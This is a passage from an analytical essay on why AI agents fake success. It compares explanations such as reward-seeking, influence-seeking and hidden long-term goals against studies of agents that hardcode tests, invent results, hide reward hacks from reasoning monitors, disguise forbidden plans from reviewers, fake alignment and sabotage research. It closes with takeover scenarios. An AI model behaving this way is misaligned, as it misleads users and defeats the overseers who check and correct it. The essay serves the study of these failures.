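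The search-page agent could be in a similar position if every request it closed in training also involved a real fix. A few training cases in which a request can be closed without a real fix might determine which goal it learns, as long as the reward favours the real fix. This was easy to ensure in CoinRun because the program always had the coin's location. On a hard-to-check task, the trainer may be unable to tell a real fix from a fake one, and could reward the fake and teach the agent the wrong goal.

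The CoinRun experiment supports the general claim that good behaviour in training can come from the wrong goal, but it isn't evidence that language models adopt any particular wrong goal. It also doesn't show what an agent does when oversight weakens, because the experimenters changed the coin's position but not the reward, and the agent had no information about any check.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether to call an agent's behaviour goal-directed. They compare how probable the behaviour would be if the agent were pursuing some reward function with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule, and they count it as goal-directed if it is more probable on average under the first assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the engineer replaces her test suite with a person who reads the agent's messages. An agent with a proxy goal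 has an 80% chance of shifting its effort to the messages, and an agent with a fixed habit has a 20% chance. If she initially considers the two equally likely, one such shift makes the goal four times as likely as the habit, and a second, independent shift makes it sixteen times as likely. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that one natural version of their calculation is impossible to carry out in practice, but the comparison shows why several changes to the check, with effects predicted beforehand, give stronger evidence than one dramatic incident.

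### A character learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, gives a more hopeful account of what training does to a language model. In this account, a model first has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters to predict text well. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The essay cites research which found that the model's internal representation of the Assistant is close to those of helpful, professional people, and that a similar pattern exists before the later training begins.

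If this is right, reinforcement learning starts from a character that is already fairly honest, whereas in CoinRun it built motives from nothing. A small reward for dishonesty might not displace that character. Similarly, in the calculation about sycophancy, the same training had much less effect on a model that rarely gave way to users.

The same account explains how honest characters could go bad. To predict what a training example will teach, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would respond that way. Researchers have trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and the models then said in unrelated conversations that they wished to harm people. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely to be malicious, and training seems to have pushed the models towards that kind of character. This did not happen when the training prompts openly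 asked for insecure code, because the models were then just following instructions. Developers call this technique inoculation prompting.

An agent rewarded for reporting made-up loading times could become more dishonest in general, which is different from having a proxy goal. A generally dishonest agent might lie about things that no grader will score, whereas an agent that wants its requests closed has no reason to lie unless the lie helps to close one. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could look for false statements in conversations where lying earns nothing.

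Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains a model's behaviour. They describe how a model could pursue a proxy goal that none of its characters has. If a company trained a model to keep users talking, the model could learn a simple mechanism that switches to another character whenever the user seems bored. Each character might be sincere, but the system as a whole would still pursue engagement. They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could make motives from outside the Assistant's character more likely. They did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

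### A mixture of heuristics

Greenblatt explains apparent-success-seeking as a mixture of motivations and habits that did well in training, an account that falls between a single goal and a single habit. An agent might have learned to list what it finished, skip parts that graders rarely check, and stop when its context window fills up. Each of these could be a fairly narrow rule, but together they would make the agent's work look better than it is on many kinds of tasks.

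One reader of his essay replied that he was understating the problem, because a model that tries to do what training would have rewarded would behave the same way. The two views are hard to tell apart on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, a collection of old rules should start to fail, whereas a model that works out what the grader rewards should adapt.

The mixture view can fit nearly everything models do, which is both an advantage and its main weakness. Its supporters can explain an agent that adapts to a new reviewer by adding the rule "find out who is checking" to the mixture, and an agent that doesn't adapt by saying the rule was missing. To make the view testable, they have to specify in advance which rules an agent has.

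### Six explanations and what they predict

An AI system can produce a false or faulty result because it lacks skill, misreads instructions or follows a narrow habit. It may also be seeking apparent success, reward or influence, or scoring well for now to serve a hidden long-term goal.

In his essay on fitness-seekers for Redwood Research, Mallen divides the systems that aim at being selected into several kinds. A reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, which means all the actions that share one reward. An influence-seeker wants to be the system that people end up using, and would give up reward now if that improved its chances. A third kind of system cares only about the rewards that follow its present action, which it adds up with later rewards counting for less:

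G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When the only reward comes at the end of the task, as is standard for language models, this system behaves just like an ordinary reward-seeker.

In OpenAI's experiment with confessions, the confession has its own reward, so it counts as a new episode. A reward-seeker therefore loses nothing by admitting that it faked something, but an influence-seeker might deny it if it expected the admission to lead to retraining.

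Mallen calls a system a schemer if it wants influence in order to serve a hidden long-term goal. He thinks training may favour reward-seekers and influence-seekers over schemers, because a schemer has to keep working out that good scores serve its real goal. If it never acts on that reasoning in training, the reasoning may fade.

The table lists what each explanation most naturally predicts. Reward-seeking and influence-seeking have separate rows because they differ most in the last column, which covers what Mallen calls an honest test. In this test, developers truthfully offer a model control over its own weights and training in an isolated environment, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

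| Explanation | A check is removed | A check is strengthened | Told that different behaviour is rewarded | Honestly offered control of its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Same errors | Same errors, but more of them come to light | Tries the new behaviour, with similar errors | No special interest |
| Misread instructions | Little change | Improves if the check makes the request clearer | Changes if it takes this as what the user wants | Does what it thinks the instructions mean |
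| Narrow habit | Same shortcut | Same shortcut, even if it no longer works | Same shortcut | No special interest |
| Apparent-success-seeking | Worse work, equally good reports | Better work where the check looks | Changes if this now counts as success | Unclear, since a high number may not feel like success at the task |
| Reward-seeking | Fakes where that pays | Works honestly once faking stops paying | Changes, even against the user's wishes | Accepts, if it believes the offer |
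| Influence-seeking | Fakes only if this won't hurt its chances of being used | Behaves well | Changes if this helps it to be used | Declines, to protect its chances |
| Hidden long-term goal | Behaves well until it can safely do otherwise | Behaves well | Changes if this keeps it in use | Declines, unless accepting serves the goal |

The predictions assume that the model believes what it is told, and they depend on whether it treats ordinary use differently from training. Mallen points out that some reward-seekers might always act as though they were in training, however strong the evidence that they aren't. Removing a check in ordinary use would then not change their behaviour unless they thought that training lacked the check too. Unchanged behaviour is therefore only weak evidence against reward-seeking.

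### Applying the table to the evidence

Lack of skill probably explains most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores in SpecBench. It can't explain why some models faked less when only the announced check changed, since the announcement didn't make the task easier. It also fits poorly with GPT-OSS-120B almost always picking the weaker review after cheating and the stronger one after honest work. A model that couldn't distinguish its cheating from honest work would have no basis for choosing differently.

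Misread instructions explain some of the behaviour. In one set of tasks with contradictory tests, adding a sentence about which instruction took priority eliminated cheating, even though a model determined to pass would still have had a reason to cheat. But misreading can't easily explain the different responses to weak and strong reviewers, or GPT-OSS-120B's choice of reviews.

In the reviewer experiments, DeepSeek v4 Pro changed its shortcut to suit the reviewer, and GPT-OSS-120B invented a log when it expected someone to read one. Habit explains these results poorly, because a model with a narrow habit would take the same shortcut whoever was checking. Habit is a good explanation for some of the overeager work in the same study. DeepSeek and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept optimising a program after a notice that nobody would keep the code, although the extra work could hardly have made them look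 successful.

The evidence also counts against the hypothesis that the models calculate expected reward exactly. DeepSeek v4 Pro didn't respond to the size of partial credit as that calculation requires, and other models often misjudged which report an audit policy favoured. A reward-seeking model could be bad at arithmetic or distrust the scoring rule, so these results count more against exact calculation than against a rough tendency to seek high scores.

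*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested what happens when a model learns that different behaviour is rewarded. The researchers trained models further on artificial documents, which led them to believe that a grader rewards something other than what users or developers want. They then measured how often the models sided with the grader and how often with the users or developers. Models sided with the grader more often as reinforcement learning progressed.

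To see whether the method could detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues also used it on a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to reward-hack. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. The larger shift shows only that the method can detect the effects of this kind of training. The unmodified model's shift is more interesting, because a fixed habit wouldn't change with new information about the grader. But it doesn't prove that the model wants reward, since the model may treat the grader's preference as the best available evidence of what its developers really want, even when they appear to have asked for something else. Mallen describes this kind of system as a variant of fitness-seeking, in which an assistant sincerely tries to help but has learned that whatever earns reward must be what people want.

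*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend. As reinforcement learning to improve a model's abilities continued, the model leaned more towards hints about what would be rewarded and less towards direct instructions. This supports Cotra's premise that training can strengthen attention to the grader. However, this training came before any safety training, and a commenter on the results noted that the released version of o3 scored lower than the two other versions tested. Safety training in between probably explains the difference, but it could have changed the model's aims or only its behaviour in such tests.

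The last column of the table has almost no evidence in it. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, a model hardly ever altered its own reward function, even after training meant to lead it to do so. This is some evidence against a strong desire for reward, but it wasn't a proper test, because nobody had offered the model control. It may also be hard to make a model believe such an offer, since it could reasonably suspect that developers will stop the test when it accepts and train it not to accept again. In further discussion of the toy environment, the researchers say that almost any mention of reward prompted long reasoning about the test's real purpose. This reasoning included several layers of what "they would want me to think", which made nearly any interpretation of the answer possible.

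Influence-seeking and hidden long-term goals are poor explanations for the visible cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR noticed and published the fact, which a model trying to look trustworthy would have reason to avoid. The many accurate confessions in OpenAI's experiment also fit a reward-seeker, or an honest model, better than a model trying to hide its faults. But neither point rules out influence-seeking or hidden goals. A system might misjudge what people will notice, and Mallen notes that a schemer may have to reward-hack in training to keep training from changing it. A model with either motive would also behave well in nearly every test, so good behaviour is little evidence against either.

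Apparent-success-seeking, a rough form of reward-seeking and Greenblatt's mixture of heuristics hold up best as explanations of the cases that look deliberate. The explanation may differ between models. GPT-OSS-120B's behaviour in the review experiments looks more like avoiding detection than DeepSeek v4 Pro's persistent optimisation does, and two Claude models never cheated on tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol usually did. A single model's motive may also vary between tasks.

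### Why written reasoning may not settle it

What models write before they act may not show what their goals are. Turner points out that a model that mentions getting reward might be using a loose phrase for doing well, repeating something it has read about AI systems, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or actually valuing it. DeepSeek v4 Pro's "Wait, I just want to pass" sounds like a confession of a proxy goal, but it may be open to similar readings.

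The sentence also may not have caused the hardcoding that followed, since replacing it had no clear effect. But replacing one sentence can't remove a goal that shows up elsewhere in the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the model lacked that goal either.

Reasoning that shows no intent to mislead is no more conclusive. Before some misleading messages, a model wrote only that it was time to summarise the work. It may have been following a habit that needed no planning, or had a motive it never wrote down. Written reasoning is most useful when it shows what the model knew. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged problems far more often in its reasoning than in its answers, so honest mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

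### What held-out checks can add

A held-out check, which the model neither sees nor trains on, can show whether a high score reflects good work. For this reason, Mallen recommends keeping some high-quality oversight out of training. If a model scores well on the training check and badly on the held-out one, its training has probably rewarded something other than good work. This gap doesn't identify the cause, since a reward-seeker, a schemer, a model with a bad habit and a model that lacks skill could all produce it.

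An experiment with two copies of a model could rule out some of these explanations. Suppose developers train one copy of the search-page agent with a check that covers price filters but not apostrophes, and another with the reverse. They then test both copies on both features with a held-out check. If both copies fail on both features, the features are probably too hard. If both copies could do both tasks at the start, and each now fails only on the feature its training check left out, lack of skill is a poor explanation, and training has taught each copy to neglect the unchecked feature.

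That result would still fit either a habit or a goal. The developers could next tell each copy, truthfully and without further training, that a new check will cover the neglected feature. An agent with a proxy goal should then start doing the neglected work if it can, while one with a habit should carry on as before. A helpful agent that had misunderstood the request might also improve, so the developers should also test a notice that explains what the user wants but says that nobody will check it. If the explanation alone improves the work, misunderstanding is the more likely cause, but if the work improves only when they announce a check, the agent probably cares about the check.

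The new check is no longer held out once the agent knows about it, so the developers would need another that they keep secret. On a hard-to-check task they may not have even one useful held-out check, because it must be able to distinguish good work from work that only looks good.

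## Whether better checks and commercial pressure remove the problem

An engineer who discovers that her agent invented a loading time can complain, stop paying or switch to a rival's product. If enough customers do this, the developer loses money and has a reason to fix the fault. Companies would then remove faked success as they would any other product defect.

### The case for expecting a fix

AI companies also use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a model that reports unfinished work as finished slows down work on the next model. Greenblatt expects this kind of behaviour to cause trouble both for research on AI capabilities and for many commercial uses. Companies can also act quickly once a fault becomes public. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o four days after it started the release.

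Some measures of the problem have already improved. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, and GPT-5 falsely claimed success less often than o3 in several of OpenAI's tests.

There is also good evidence that developers can train away a failure once they can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to train away ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and answering confidently without knowing. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions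 and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Each benchmark score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Chen and colleagues combined these fractions with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on only the easiest benchmark. A method that closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of zero. One that closes 0.4 of the gap on all three has a geometric mean of 0.4.

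For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to nearly all the simulated conversations in which an auditing tool tried to provoke the failure. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. On all seven failures the researchers covered, the best agent method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

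In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so the result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

All ten failures already had public benchmarks. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which may produce many proxy goals.

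The agents assigned to reduce cheating also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the attempts produced a method that the study reported as its best, and the rate is low for long, unsupervised work. But the count comes from an AI monitor, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade it.

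### What customers can punish

Customers only punish the fakes they notice. Suppose an honest failure costs the developer $1 in future business, a fake that the customer notices costs $5, and an unnoticed fake costs nothing. If customers notice a share v of fakes, the average fake costs 5v dollars, so honesty is better for business only if v is above 0.2. The developer faces the same kind of threshold as the agent in the small model of faking.

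v is probably high for the search page, because shoppers will complain if the page stays slow. It might be 1% for a report on which country a shop should expand into, because the advice may take years to fail and a bad result could have many other causes.

But customers can pool what they learn. If 10,000 customers each receive one fake and have a 1% chance of noticing it, about 100 will notice. One well-documented discovery can also cost a company far more than one sale. Pooling helps much less on hard-to-check tasks, where even experts may not recognise the fake.

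Customers may also reward the wrong thing, as they did when they approved of GPT-4o's flattery. *The Verification Horizon* is more favourable about feedback from users of coding agents. It treats users as the most faithful judges of their own intent, and reports that training on signals from their conversations and behaviour improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The two cases differ because users soon learn whether a program they asked for runs, but may never learn that the encouragement they asked for was bad advice.

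Greenblatt expects commercial incentives to help, perhaps a lot, but doubts they will solve the harder-to-measure versions of the problem. He worries most about unsupervised AI work on very confusing conceptual questions, and companies have little commercial reason to improve that work. Much also depends on how companies fix the faults they notice, since some fixes change which bad behavior goes uncaught and others change what the agent learns.

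### Raising the chance of detection

Tests, model judges and human experts each have a weakness as checks, so *The Verification Horizon* combines several safeguards for coding tasks. The Qwen team removed future versions of the code from the agents' reach, cut off internet access where a task didn't need it, filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and had a monitor review what the agents did.

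On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% with the filter and monitor in place, and the share they solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The hacking figures include only hacks that the reviewers recognised, since any other hack would look like a clean solution.

The team also measured which shortcuts were still associated with passing after it had secured the environment. Overall, about 60% of attempts passed. The pass rate was 41% when the agent tampered with the scoring program and 72% when it retrieved an existing solution. Training on the test results alone would therefore tend to discourage tampering and encourage retrieval. The associations were weak, but they illustrate why *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve and that developers must keep rebuilding their checks.

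Developers can automate some of this rebuilding. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found exploitable checks in 409 (22%) of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. They then built a loop in which one AI agent attacks a check and another repairs it. The attacker can read the check's code but must submit its work from a separate environment, so it can't edit the check. After each repair, the system confirms that known honest solutions still pass and that a fresh agent can still solve the task honestly.

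A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ran this loop on 102 tasks from the Terminal Bench benchmark. Three stronger models then tried to cheat. The table gives the percentage of cheating attempts that succeeded before and after the repairs.

| Model | Cheating without hints | Cheating with known exploits | Cheating after reading the check | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 92.5 |
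| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 79.1 |

Keeping the honest success rate steady is hard. In a simpler version, Zeng and colleagues collected a batch of attacks and repaired each check once, without the safeguards for honest work. Claude Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 72.5% of attempts after reading the check, and its honest success rate fell to 83.0%.

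In the small model, a check that only fails a fake adds no penalty, so an agent on the hard task stays honest only if fakes fail more than 80% of the time. After the repairs, Claude Opus 5's fakes failed about 88% of the time without hints but only 37% when it had read the check. By that threshold, the repaired checks would deter it only in the first case. Zeng and colleagues had asked the models to cheat, so their results measure how often fakes succeed and leave open how often a model would try to cheat unasked.

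Work that a program can't check needs a different kind of reviewer. Greenblatt wrote prompts and review steps aimed at the specific faults he had seen. These resolved roughly 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. He had to use his own judgment to design them, and he expects any such measure to work less well once the system is optimising against it.

Better checks can improve behaviour without changing the agent's aim. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen recommends better rewards for safety research on this basis. An agent that wants to score well only needs to learn what now earns a high score, so a little training may be enough to redirect it. Truthfully describing the new reward might even work without training, provided developers have been honest about rewards in the past. But a developer who relies on this must keep finding new gaps in the checks before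 the agent does.

### Training against the fakes that were caught

A developer who catches an agent making up a loading time can penalise that response in training. The agent may then learn to stop making up results, or only to avoid the kinds of fabrication that get caught.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking. The monitor was good at finding hacks. But when they made its output part of the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model learned to keep hacking without revealing its intentions in its reasoning, so the monitor detected less of the misbehaviour.

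For example, suppose an agent makes honest attempts 75% of the time, obvious fakes 20% of the time and well-hidden fakes 5% of the time. The developer catches every obvious fake and no hidden ones, so obvious fakes get a reward of 0 and hidden fakes get 1. Honest attempts get 0.2 in partial credit because the task is hard. As in the earlier calculation about sycophancy, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(kr) and rescales. At k = 2, obvious fakes fall from 20% to 12%, but hidden ones rise from 5% to 22%. The total rate of faking therefore rises from 25% to 34%, although the developer sees only the fall in obvious fakes.

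The outcome depends on how often the agent hides its fakes before training. If it does so only 0.1% of the time, the same training raises hidden fakes to 0.5%, but total faking falls from about 20% to 15%. Training against caught cases can therefore reduce faking early on but increase it later, if the agent gets better at hiding.

In other experiments, models also moved towards behaviour that a filter missed. During training, the booking assistant in the study by Williams and colleagues switched to a form of manipulation that their filter was worse at catching. A model that has finished training can also think of concealment for itself. One of the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues planned to vary the wording of its forbidden training data so that it could defend the data as generic.

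Rewarding honest admissions avoids part of this difficulty because it gives the agent an alternative to hiding. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks and its work on confessions both take this approach. The approach still depends on a grader that can distinguish a truthful admission from a false denial.

### Changing the lesson of a successful hack

Checks will miss some hacks in any long training run, so developers also try to limit what a model learns from them. Anthropic studied what models learn from such hacks in November 2025, using coding environments from its own production training. A model that learned to hack the tests in these environments also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training in a chat format made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working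 as an agent.

Inoculation prompting, which here meant giving the model permission during training to hack the tests, largely prevented this spread, although the model still hacked.

This repair targets the spread, so it doesn't by itself stop the engineer's agent from faking a result. Greenblatt says that inoculation prompting and training in good character have not overcome the problems he sees in practice. An appendix to his essay, written mostly by Mallen, describes a conflict between inoculation and training on real customers' work, a repair that companies have commercial reasons to use. Inoculation works best when the model reads the permission before responding. If an agent has already changed a customer's live system, the developer may be unable to rerun the job with the permission included. The developer can then only attach the permission to a response the model produced without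 it.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) also raises the concern that common interventions can leave this wider misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it. For example, an agent might behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a request resembles its old training prompts. A developer whose tests included no similar requests would wrongly conclude that the intervention had worked.

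### You get what you measure

All of these repairs depend on someone noticing a fault. Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that this dependence could eventually cost people much of their influence over the future. In his example, a system trying to persuade a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whatever works. It can't use the same trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked.

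Organisations already find easily measured goals easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the difference. For a while, people would notice bad proxies and improve them. As the systems became more complex, improving the proxies would become too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people would hand that job to systems that also pursue measurable goals. Companies would report rising profits and people would become richer for a time, so there might be no clear moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

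Christiano did not present this as the most likely future. In the discussion of the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe by doing a good enough job of making AI systems that try to do what people want.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the scenario is inconsistent with the large literature on agency failures, in which people hired to act for others serve themselves instead. His example, quoted in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, is a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom. Hanson thinks it far from obvious that a more capable adviser would leave the child worse off.

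Stuart Armstrong replied that economic models of agency assume enforceable contracts, and that institutions might fail to enforce them against advanced AI. These models also rarely consider agents more intelligent than the people they work for.

Hanson and Christiano could both be right about the same kingdom. Suppose the child can measure the treasury but not the fairness of the courts, and each starts at 10. A brilliant adviser raises the treasury to 20 but lets fairness fall to 5. The total rises to 25, so the child is better off, as Hanson expects, but has lost control over the fairness of the courts. Whether that loss eventually outweighs the gain depends on how far the neglect goes and whether anyone can reverse it.

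Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, thinks the original essay is weakest on that second condition because it explains little about why people couldn't change course. He suggests that competition would put anyone who gave up a profitable proxy at a disadvantage. His example is a police chief who suspects that a crime-prediction program is biased but keeps it because removing it could raise the reported crime rate. He also suggests that those who benefit would lobby against regulation, and that improving metrics would make it unclear whether anything was wrong. Society might also come to depend on the systems, and the systems might resist changes.

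In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found people's dependence on the systems and the systems' own resistance more convincing than the other reasons. He also questioned the policing example, since people who considered the long-term effects might still prefer a program that reduces crime to human decisions that are more expensive and also biased. Clarke's mechanisms make it harder to rely on commercial pressure alone, because competition can also keep a bad measure in place.

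### Safety research that only looks sound

Mallen makes a similar argument about a nearer danger. Several AI companies hope to use AI systems to do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. He argues that an agent that only tries to do well in ways someone might check will produce safety research that looks careful but isn't. Work on AI capabilities would suffer less, because researchers can run experiments to see whether scores go up. Capabilities would then advance faster than people's ability to make AI systems safe, and reports of good safety work would give false reassurance. He compares this to a Potemkin village, a row of attractive fronts with nothing behind them.

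The first premise, about the agent's aim, has mixed support. Some models adapt their work to the expected check, but nobody has shown that current models are pure score-seekers. Redwood Research adds that the same flaws in the research could have other causes. A model may lack good habits for hard-to-check work because training never gave it useful feedback, or it may not try very hard.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any hidden motive. It focuses on tasks that lack clear criteria and that people misjudge in systematic ways. Training on human approval teaches an agent to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain, even in an agent with no wish to deceive, are convincing ones that reviewers tend to miss.

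One such task is combining evidence. Suppose the odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals start out even, and each of ten studies halves them. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong and the studies provide no evidence. The probability is then about 5%, even though no study has a mistake in its data. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one model do most of the research, because the copies share their training and probably many of their blind spots.

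The premise that safety research is harder to check than capabilities research is only partly true. Chen and colleagues found ten safety problems that agents could work on with benchmarks. Capabilities research also involves judgments that no benchmark can settle, such as which idea deserves a year of work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did the engineering for two ordinary AI research projects, but experts rejected the papers. The difference is clearest for safety questions that nobody can safely test, such as what a very capable model would do if it could seize power.

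Science usually corrects its errors through repeated experiments. Physicists once believed that a substance called the ether carried light waves, but they abandoned the idea after experiments failed to support it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers may not get the same chance, because the release of a dangerous model could be the test that exposes an overconfident assessment. This concern applies to a final decision about a very capable system, but less to current systems, whose failures developers can often observe and repair.

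Even if Mallen is right about the agents, the effect on safety is uncertain. He grants that poor AI labour could help if it slowed capabilities research and gave people more time to do safety work themselves. The skills that make an agent good at hard-to-check research might also speed up capabilities research.

### Whether skill at checkable work carries over

The optimistic case could still be right if models that learn to do checkable work well and honestly do other work the same way. Some AI developers expect training on an ever wider range of tasks to have this effect. For example, models already write well, although no program can fully check whether writing is good.

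Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge most writing reliably enough to train on it directly, so writing is weak evidence about tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong. Their example is designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. A developer could instead train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing experiments. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict their flawed results, and the developer has no direct way to check the experiments it designs.

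Chen and colleagues found that training agents on several benchmarks also improved their results on a benchmark and audits they had not optimised, so the claim that repair stops where measurement stops is false if taken literally. Training on a single benchmark did not generalise, which suggests that breadth matters. However, the researchers could measure the improvement on the new tests, and the crucial case is one where nobody can measure it.

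A solution needs both skill and honesty, and one may carry over to new tasks without the other. An agent that learns to write excellent code may become better at research without becoming more willing to report that its research failed. Conversely, an agent that always reports its doubts would still be unreliable if it didn't notice its own mistakes.

Researchers can study this with tasks that are hard for the agent's overseer but not for someone else. Bowkis and colleagues suggest work that experts can check but non-experts can't, and research questions whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. A non-expert could supervise the agent, and researchers could use the known answer to judge whether the supervision had worked. Good results would support the optimistic case, but the hardest safety questions might still differ from those with known answers.

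### Greenblatt's forecasts

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he had described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main things limiting the models' usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. If the 70% includes the 45%, that leaves about 25% for a large but incomplete improvement and about 30% for less than that.

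Greenblatt's forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the new models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and similarly difficult to check. So if a model in April 2027 honestly completes the tasks those models failed, that alone won't show whether the forecasts were right. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where experts often disagree, programs can't help with checking, and checking an answer may not be much easier than producing one. He also expects, with less confidence, that it will persist on tasks where a fairly quick review by an expert with AI assistance isn't enough, and in subtler forms on tasks that are easier to check.

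Halfway through the year, the evidence is mixed. Opus 4.8 reported negative results honestly in the six-day research projects, and agents running the same model cheated in only 2.4% of the methods they proposed in Chen and colleagues' study. But both groups of agents worked under close review, and the second group had a clear numerical score. Greenblatt had seen the most cheating on very hard tasks without such a score. In June, METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

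Around the time of the forecast, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task 29% of the time, and Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default. Running the same tests on later models would show whether these particular faults are disappearing, but it would be weaker evidence about the forecast, which concerns long, loosely specified work. Nobody appears to have repeated Greenblatt's tasks with newer models.

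### Wasted work, misplaced trust and loss of control

The best-documented harm from the remaining problem is wasted work. Greenblatt spent time tuning a result that turned out to rest on cheating, and METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass a widely used set of tests. Many of those patches were genuine attempts that fell short, so the estimate doesn't measure the harm from proxy goals. But wasted work affects customers directly, so companies have good reason to reduce it.

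Misplaced trust is harder for customers to notice, because someone who relies on a false report may never learn that it was false. In experiments, people approved more wrong answers after models were trained in ways that rewarded persuasion, and reviewer models accepted misleading accounts of agents' work. These cases are relatively small. Mallen and Bowkis describe a larger danger, in which a company releases an unsafe model because its safety research was wrong but convincing, though this is still an argument about the future. Commercial pressure offers limited protection against it, because a company that wrongly believes its model is safe has no obvious reason to keep checking.

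Loss of control would mean that people could no longer correct or stop AI systems. Redwood Research describes several ways score-seeking could lead to this, which Mallen presents as speculative. One copy of a model might develop a more ambitious goal during a long task and spread it to other copies through shared memory. Someone trying to take power might win a system's help by offering it reward. A far more capable system might also disempower people because controlling its own score was the surest way to keep that score high.

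Mallen thinks such systems would be safer than ones with a hidden long-term plan. Many would want something developers could easily give them, and a system that cares only about its own reward might readily report another system's misconduct. Their early misbehaviour should also be easy to notice, although he fears it might never look serious enough to make companies stop.

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay raised a different objection, that a system which only makes its work look good would also fail at a takeover. Greenblatt answered that this depends on why the work is bad. An incompetent system would fail, but one that neglects safety research because nobody can check it might still do excellent work when success is easy to verify, as it is for a factory or an army.

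The attack on Hugging Face is the closest real event. It suggests that pursuing a score can lead agents to cross serious security boundaries, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a future system would try to stop people from correcting it.
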